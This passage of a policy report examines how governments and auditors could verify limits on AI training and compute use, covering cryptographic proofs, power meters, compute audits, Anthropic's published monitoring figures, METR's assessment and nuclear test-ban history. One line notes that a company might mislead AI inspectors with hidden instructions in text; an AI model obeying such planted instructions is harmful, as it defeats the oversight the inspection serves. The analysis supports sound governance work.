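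The obstacle has been the computing time that proofs require. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip produces about 108 proofs a day, while the fleet in Cankaya's example answers 17 billion requests.

Proving only a sample of requests takes much less computation. Cankaya calculates that the operator could generate about 11,000 proofs a day with 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet, for the same assurance, assuming that the computation zkLLM needs keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in tests on much smaller models. In a later note, Cankaya wrote that he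 had underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would be practical, and that this made his draft outdated.

Training takes far more computation than answering one request. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that the developer publish hashes of intermediate results throughout a run, while network taps record what the servers send each other. An auditor would choose training steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that it computed them correctly. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months.

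Most of the added overhead comes from making the chips calculate in a reproducible order, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to generate the proofs, and nobody has measured the rest of the overhead at frontier scale. The proposal covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, runs spread across data centres, or reinforcement learning, which Anthropic says has added much of its models' recent capability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as extensions of the same design.

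### Power meters and compute accounting

Power meters reveal relatively little about a company's work, which makes them easier for a rival to accept. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange updates, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for this rhythm, which in one example repeats about once a second. It compares two explanations of the meter readings, either that the data centre is running its declared inference or that it has replaced some of that work with training.

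The operator also controls much of the equipment between the chips and the meter, and can alter the signal. Ansari reports that software has distinguished training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using data on power, network traffic and chip activity. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody had systematically tested the software against one who was.

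Meters can also help with compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done:

unexplained compute = estimated total compute − compute used for verified work

The accuracy of compute accounting depends on the accuracy of the compute estimate. In the earlier example of 26,000 H100s running for 100 days, a 10% error could hide 9 × 10^24 operations, more than twice what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of estimating compute from an H100's power use to within 10%. Compute accounting with errors of that size could reveal a large hidden training run, but could not enforce the 10^24-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

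The verifier can narrow the gap by checking how much memory is in use. In one method, the verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data and then requests pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that has secretly used the space for something else can't return them in time. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling storage drives would take hours. The servers can't do their normal work during this time.

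### Inference-only checks and verified training

Confirming that a cluster does only inference is easier than verifying what it is training. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up a few kilobytes, while a training update for a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, some 250 million times as much. Inspectors could therefore separate a data centre into groups of a few hundred chips and allow only small amounts of traffic between them. The groups could still serve customers but would struggle to work together on a frontier training run.

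A verified training run needs those large transfers, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or sample data from the very fast links inside it, which costs more. The verifier also needs more records, because repeating a training step requires the weights as they were at that step. For a 405-billion-parameter model, one copy of the weights is about 810 gigabytes, so copies from 100 consecutive steps take up 81 terabytes, and copies from every step of a 100,000-step run would take up 81,000 terabytes. Developers can save fewer copies and recalculate the steps between them, but only if training is exactly reproducible.

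This difference affects which limits governments can enforce first. A pause that requires companies to use all their compute for customers, as Lifland and colleagues suggested, needs something close to an inference-only check. Enforcing pacing requires the verifier to examine the training itself. The contrast supports the claim that enforcing fine limits depends on technology, because the more precise rule requires techniques that are much less developed.

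Even the simpler check, that a cluster runs only inference, could miss training done elsewhere. The cluster could generate answers for reinforcement learning or distillation, and the company could use them to train a model on chips that inspectors don't know about. Allowing only fixed, approved weights into the cluster would make reinforcement learning harder, because the developer has to replace the model's weights as it learns. But it would not prevent distillation from a finished model, so an inference-only check still depends on an accurate inventory of chips.

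### Enforcing a list of approved models

The same equipment can enforce a deployment limit that lets companies run only approved models. After testing a model, the regulator adds the hash of its weights to a list. The verifier then samples the company's answers, and the sealed environment confirms that the weights match an entry on the list before re-running the requests. If the company had used another model or altered the approved one, some of the new answers would differ from the sampled ones.

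The regulator would not need to see the weights or read the answers, and Cankaya notes that checking a model against a list requires no judgement. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because customers and developers also want to know that nobody has tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

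Such a check could also cover models that a company uses only internally, because taps would record their answers in the same way as answers to customers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives one example, verifying that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed certain evaluations. The check would also make Amodei's proposed waiting period easier to enforce, since the regulator could allow a new model to run only on the testers' servers until the period ended.

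However, developers change their models often, and every change to the weights produces a new hash. The regulator would have to decide which changes require new tests, and a strict policy could delay security fixes as well as more capable versions. The list's reliability also depends on the quality of the evaluations behind it.

Rules about how people use an approved model are much harder to check. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors read the sampled answers inside the sealed environment to look for forbidden uses, such as help with weapons. The inspectors would have to make judgements, and a company might try to mislead them with instructions hidden in the text. Comparing hashes avoids both problems but can't show what a request was for.

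### Pilots and readiness

Cankaya's design goals are for the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. The only evidence on cost so far comes from small experiments and estimates for single components.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot re-runs samples using DiFR, a statistical method that checks whether an answer could have come from the declared model, allowing for small rounding differences. This tests the central part of Cankaya's design on real hardware, but not the complete system, which includes a sealed environment and rival computers.

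Lucid Computing, a startup, is working with a government-funded research institute in Europe to install verification equipment in a cluster that does real work. The first version covers two servers with eight H100s each and tests claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's specialists will try to defeat the system, using a plan that Lucid does not review beforehand, and will publish the results even if the attacks succeed. The project will last 18 months.

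Independent attacks are especially valuable here because the designs described so far have mostly faced criticism on paper. According to a review by Amodo that Lucid cites, nobody had started adversarial tests of re-running systems, and the security of the computers that do the re-running was not on track. The pilot has only 16 chips, compared with 26,000 in the earlier training example. Lucid says that scaling up is unsolved, that the system can't detect undeclared chips and that it is not yet good enough for a treaty.

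In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from speculative to ready to use. The mechanisms most useful for a treaty were also the least mature. On-chip counters, cryptographic proofs of training and chips that enforce limits themselves all needed more research. Of the six mechanisms Ansari classed as verification, only physical inspection was ready to use at the standard a treaty would need.

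The ratings come from published research, and Ansari chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed. The list does not treat network taps with re-running as a separate mechanism, although Amodo is now building a pilot of that method. It therefore probably understates what governments could install on existing chips. Chip-based methods are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure on-chip counter would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread widely. By then China may depend less on foreign chipmakers, and the few companies that now make advanced chips may no longer be able to put the same counter in nearly all of them.

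## Auditing how companies divide their computing power

An auditor working under domestic law has an easier job than a treaty inspector because it can demand a company's logs instead of relying on the network taps and cryptographic proofs that rival states would need. But auditors have no agreed way to calculate figures from those logs, such as the share of compute used to make models more capable.

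*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, have an independent auditor verify these disclosures, and then shift compute away from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen both work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A.

### From workload logs to a published figure

Each company would keep a database that accounts for all the chip-hours it uses. The entry for a research job would record its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. The entry for inference would record the customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trained on the result. If an AI agent started an experiment, the entry would identify the agent, so an auditor could trace research that no person launched. If a customer's contract stops the company from keeping conversations,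 the database would record only how much text the model handled, and the auditor would need another way to confirm that the customer was real.

Companies use several kinds of chip, so the next step is to convert chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can change the measured split considerably. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers with 300,000 H100s. Research takes 57% of the company's compute if a new chip counts as four H100s, but 40% if it counts as two. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish the rates they use.

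The company then sorts each job into capabilities work or other work, using AI classifiers and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company, before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development (R&D) | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
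| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows both count as capabilities compute, which makes 66% without pacing and 20% with it.

A percentage cap on research compute still lets research grow as the company's total compute grows. Anthropic's spending on compute rises about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company's compute grew that fast, research capped at 20% would be back at its old absolute level after about ten months. The company would stay roughly ten months behind where it would otherwise have been, or 13 months behind with a cap of 15%. This arithmetic assumes that research depends only on compute, but the result is close to the rough estimate in the blog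 version of Larsen and Dean's (2026) proposal. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They think a year is probably not enough, and would use it to set up something more durable.

Companies might publish their figures every two weeks, with an error estimate and short descriptions of, say, 30 projects from the non-capabilities category. An auditor would pick the projects at random, giving larger ones a better chance of selection. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time, though somebody would still have to recognise it from the description. Dean and Larsen also want companies to be penalised for false reports. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California's SB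 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect a chief executive who could be liable for a wrong number to check it carefully.

They concede that this basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Companies could carry out two of the evasions that worry them most without an outright lie, by using someone else's computing power or by describing capabilities work as something else. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

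If that means 6% of total compute, a company reporting 20% might really be using 26%, which is nearly a third over the cap but far below 66%. You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 6% of that is about $600 million. At the rental price used earlier, that would pay for about four training runs of 10^26 operations. Audits this accurate could limit a whole research programme but could not rule out a single secret run.

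### Which rules need these records

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule for pacing AI development needs verified records of how companies use their compute, unless the rule simply switches off the chips. A company can break almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that auditors can't see, so auditors have to check for undeclared compute as well as declared. Lifland says the same problem applies to safety requirements, since a company told to monitor all its AI agents could turn the monitoring off on a cluster it had not reported. He rates his confidence in these claims as "medium".

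Rules that do not mention compute are the hardest case for the argument. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss rules that delay a company's internal use of its own models. Under a six-month lag, researchers could use only models at least six months old for AI research. Under a freeze, they could not use any model above a chosen capability level. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a short version of such a delay, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute around. elifland and romeo rate compute caps as equally good or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research at once and the other rules have longer-term benefits.

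To enforce a lag, an auditor could begin by checking which model each internal job was running, which is easier to establish than what the job was for. But Lifland points out that researchers could get around the rule by using the company's public product, or a rival's, and bringing the results back in. The auditor would therefore also have to separate internal from external use and account for every chip, which is most of what a compute allocation disclosure requires.

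Auditors could still catch some violations without compute records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR learned when each Anthropic model became available to most of the company's employees, and used those dates in its assessment of the company. A company that gave a banned model to thousands of people would struggle to hide this from an interviewer. A small team that ran thousands of AI agents on the banned model would be much harder to catch without compute records. As AI does more research by itself, fewer people will know enough to report a breach.

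Other rules need no allocation records. A regulator can see when a company releases a model to the public, and can read a safety plan or an incident report. But these rules don't slow research inside the company, so they fall outside Lifland's claim. Rules on staff are closer to a counterexample. IFP suggests rewarding companies that move both compute and talent away from automated AI research once it passes a danger threshold. Payroll records and interviews could show which staff had moved.

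In July, Lifland and colleagues proposed a simple pause in which all compute would serve outside customers. Enforcing it would still require auditing compute, but the audit would be much easier. Any research job would break the rule, so nobody would have to decide what kind of research it was.

Lifland also allows that a reader might think auditors can verify delays to training runs without these disclosures, but argues that such delays work much better if research slows too, since otherwise unused algorithmic progress builds up. In several of these cases, Lifland calls the disclosures "necessary (or at least highly desirable)", and the weaker claim is easier to defend. The records are indispensable for a cap on research compute, and they make a delay much harder to evade. Publishing them is less important. Lifland treats it as desirable but not required, because an auditor can enforce a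 limit with unpublished figures.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic released its three measurements on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The company tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research used about 12%.

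These percentages leave out the compute that served customers, so they can't show how much of Anthropic's total went to capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's imaginary company has a similar balance without pacing, with 4 of its 68 points of R&D compute, or 6%, going to non-capabilities work. With pacing, the share is 37%. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the figure does not measure its whole safety effort. That is reasonable, but it makes a rise or fall in the percentage hard to interpret. The figure covers one week, which Anthropic chose.

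IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Anthropic made the estimate by drawing about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouping them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation. An outsider checking the 26% figure would need the documents as well as the method, and might prefer a grader built by another company.

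Anthropic's figures on oversight come from its own monitoring systems. One checks agents' actions before they are carried out. In August it checked more than a billion actions and stopped about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations each week, and people examine the 50 or so with the highest priority.

Anthropic has published more than the law requires, and it described its methods so that other companies could copy them. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The September figures are better organised, but they were still released voluntarily.

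### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's assessment, published in November, is the best evidence so far of what an outsider can learn with the company's cooperation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

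METR concluded that, on tasks with a clear goal, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. The part of its analysis that outsiders can follow best rests on Anthropic's capability index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analytical choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

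Most of the METR team settled on "about twice" partly because of evidence they were not allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. For a regulator deciding how urgently to act, almost nothing else in the assessment would be as useful as that analysis.

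Access to private information changed the answer in at least one case. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR read a private version in which the company gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

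METR had also reviewed an earlier risk report, from February. It objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and vague questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). A careful reader can make that sort of criticism from outside the company, but recalculating the company's number took private data.

METR's access was also limited. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders have only the company's own figure of 6%. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

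Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and one member of the assessment team declined a job offer from Anthropic. The published report answers part of this criticism, since METR reached an unwelcome conclusion about the early warning threshold and said openly how much Anthropic had removed. It doesn't answer the objection about authority. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions as commercially sensitive. Letting a regulator read the material in confidence would address that concern, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

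### Safety work or capabilities work

An auditor with every log and full legal powers would still have to decide what each project was for, which can be difficult. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, hoping to make AI systems follow human wishes. The method also turned models that only continued a piece of text into chatbots that people would pay for. An auditor could have recorded the exact chip-hours, code and data of the early experiments and still not known whether to count them as safety research or product development.

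Dean and Larsen count any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and think the exact wording matters little, as long as companies can't classify work that substantially advances capabilities as something else. But an auditor has to classify a project before anyone knows what it will lead to. Research into how a model works internally, for example, may or may not reveal a major inefficiency in training.

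Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a workable definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should hold even if companies relabel their work to avoid the restriction, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how the definition applies. They note that counting everything an AI company does as "capabilities" would meet all three, but they reject that option because it would leave no separate room for safety research and would restrict outside access to models, which spreads power and information more widely. As a compromise, they would count doubtful work as capabilities and ignore activities that use little compute. If disputes became unmanageable, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

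Classifying ambiguous projects as "capabilities" would discourage some safety research. If capabilities work were capped at 20% of a company's compute, a safety project that used 2% and was classified as capabilities would take up a tenth of the allowance. Managers would have to choose between it and a project that improved the next model, and they would often choose the latter. Large safety experiments on frontier models would be most at risk.

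Leaning the other way makes cheating easier, and a cap gives companies more compute to mislabel. In Dean and Larsen's example, R&D outside the capabilities category grows from 4% of compute to 11%. A company that mislabelled half of it would raise its true capabilities share from 20% to about 25%. Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. This would reduce the benefit of mislabelling, but any capabilities research published as safety work would then help competitors too.

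The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much reallocating compute would help. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts it to 51%, within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Auditors would need to know how often it does, and they can't learn that from chip-hours.

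## Nuclear arms control and the technology to verify it

Amodo, the firm piloting network taps, credits verification technology with making nuclear agreements possible and names two programmes as models for AI. Project Vela, begun in 1959, was an American effort to detect nuclear explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. If verification technology has to come first, treaties should have followed improvements in the instruments. Limits on nuclear testing are a good place to check this, because governments argued about detection for four decades and left detailed records.

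### From the Geneva talks to the 1963 treaty

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout, and by the mid-1950s public alarm about it had put a test ban on the agenda. The United States wanted a control system before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the agreement first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists start by working out how to detect tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he agreed in May, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

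The experts met in Geneva that July and August and agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most tests in the air or the sea. A deep underground test releases no debris, so the main evidence is its seismic waves, which can look much like those of an earthquake. The experts had data from only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT). They recommended a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts and expected it to identify 90% of underground events of 5 kilotons or more.

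The agreement soon collapsed. After new underground tests in October 1958, American seismologists concluded that the network could reliably detect only explosions above about 20 kilotons. Physicists at RAND also calculated that a bomb set off inside a very large cavern might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a 1-kiloton one.

When the experts met again in late 1959, they split by nationality. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how the two delegations fitted different lines to data from the same few American explosions. With M for seismic magnitude, Y for the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10, the lines were:

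American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A 1-kiloton test would have a magnitude of 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference greatly affected estimates of how many earthquakes a year would be stronger than such a test. The Americans estimated 25,000, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. The data were sparse enough to support both lines, and Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to disagree.

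The American estimates were much too pessimistic. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell apart from a 5-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the number was about zero.

Knowledge of how to detect nuclear tests came largely from research funded by the US government. National support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year before 1960. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year, and Congress provided it through Project Vela. The project paid for about 125 standardised seismic stations around the world. Vela also built satellites to detect radiation from explosions in space. The first pair went into orbit in October 1963, days after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they were meant to monitor, took effect.

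That treaty came after a long dispute over inspections. In early 1963 President Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a ban on all tests even if the two had agreed on a number. In July the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has no verification provisions, and the parties would rely on national technical means, which are instruments such as satellites and seismometers that a state can use to monitor others without access to their territory.

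The 1963 treaty banned roughly what each side could detect by itself, which supports the view that technology determines what governments can limit. But leaving out underground tests also suited the armed forces. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made extensive underground testing a condition of their support, and over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Public pressure had mostly been about fallout, which underground tests largely contain. All three explanations fit the treaty, so its terms don't show which mattered most.

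Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete test ban as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. Governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, so something other than detection held them back for more than 25 years.

### Reading a bomb's yield from a seismic wave

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 overnight because the defence secretary insisted. Seismologists thought they could monitor any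 of these limits from outside the Soviet Union. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegations had left the number to the two leaders.

To enforce a threshold, a monitor has to measure an explosion as well as detect it. Seismologists use a formula of the same kind as the two rival lines of 1959:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude of the explosion's P waves, the fastest seismic waves, averaged over many stations. The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, and they differ from place to place. The rock deep under the American test site in Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through. Richards and Zavales give these published constants:

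Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the most the treaty allows. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or about 6.08. An American analyst who knows only the Nevada constants works backwards:

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67, so Y ≈ 467 kilotons

A legal test would appear to have more than three times the permitted yield. The Soviet Union would have had to keep its tests below about 44 kilotons for this analyst to judge them legal.

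American officials had reason to expect this error. In 1965 they had set off 80 kilotons in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300. The remedy was to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula, and the argument moved to the size of the correction. According to Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the US government used 0.2 from 1977, although the evidence for Semipalatinsk pointed to about 0.45. The same 150-kiloton test then gives these results:

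| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's figure | 264 kilotons |
| 0.4, the difference between the two formulas at 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's figure | 130 kilotons |

Van der Vink and Paine say the scientific panel behind the official figure deliberately chose a low one to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. A low figure is defensible for an intelligence agency that wants to know the worst case, but it works badly as a test of compliance because it makes legal explosions near the limit look illegal. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

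Some critics of the treaty thought the correction was already too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it so that apparent 300-kiloton violations would count as compliant. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that several of the largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine reply that this much scatter in the estimates would be expected from tests at or below the limit.

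Announced yields from a few Soviet explosions would have settled most of the dispute over measuring Soviet tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty provided for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange such data, but only on ratification, and some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The exchange took place in 1988, twelve years after the treaty's limit on yields took effect.

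### Demands for certainty

Defence officials also presented the remaining uncertainty to Congress in a misleading way. Seismic estimates had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The officials said a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been as large as 300, and treated the range as a margin within which a country could cheat. But a country that tested at 300 kilotons would have had only about one chance in 40 of a reading of 150 or less, and the same chance of a reading above 600.

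Combining different kinds of seismic wave reduces the uncertainty. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√n)

Combining two methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 reduces the factor to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Van der Vink and Paine write that officials kept quoting a factor of 2 to policymakers because the government had not formally adopted combined measurements.

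President Reagan instead called for a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The administration said this would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In the Joint Verification Experiment, CORRTEX put an American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. According to TASS, the Soviet news agency, distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140 kilotons. US officials said the test was legal, which was possible given CORRTEX's margin of error, but they had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

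The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty in September 1990, 16 years after the signing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes this to the success of the joint experiment. Van der Vink and Paine think the delay had more to do with American disagreement about whether to limit testing at all. CORRTEX cannot measure secret tests, because technicians have to drill a hole beside the bomb before the test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in government liked CORRTEX for this reason, since time spent on it held off pressure for a complete ban.

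Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and van der Vink worked for a university consortium that was installing more. Still, the record of offers and refusals supports their argument. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a seismic station near Moscow, but the United States then withdrew the proposal, citing export controls after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. By then the environmental group had placed three stations around the Soviet test site under a private agreement.

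Officials had noticed the political uses of verification much earlier. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a meeting about the new seismic data, where one participant said the United States would be in a "far better public relations position" if the talks broke down over controls than over their link to general disarmament. A government that doesn't want a treaty can ask for more certainty than any instrument provides, which voters will accept more easily than a plain refusal.

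### The comprehensive ban

Congress ended American nuclear testing with a 1992 law that imposed a nine-month moratorium and prohibited tests after 1996 unless another country was still testing. Negotiations on a worldwide ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, and governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Its monitoring network has about 300 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in its record.

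The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that small or muffled tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own ageing warheads. The treaty cannot enter into force until the United States and several other named countries ratify it. Until then, the monitoring network can detect a suspicious tremor, but no treaty body has the legal power to send inspectors to the site.

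### Counting missiles from space and at the factory gate

Agreements on missiles give the technology-first view better support. In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missile numbers, but the talks failed. In 1972 the two countries signed the similar SALT I agreements, which limited launchers such as the silos that hold long-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the change to improved spy satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without entering its territory.

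The agreements also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. But a satellite photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted more of them to each missile.

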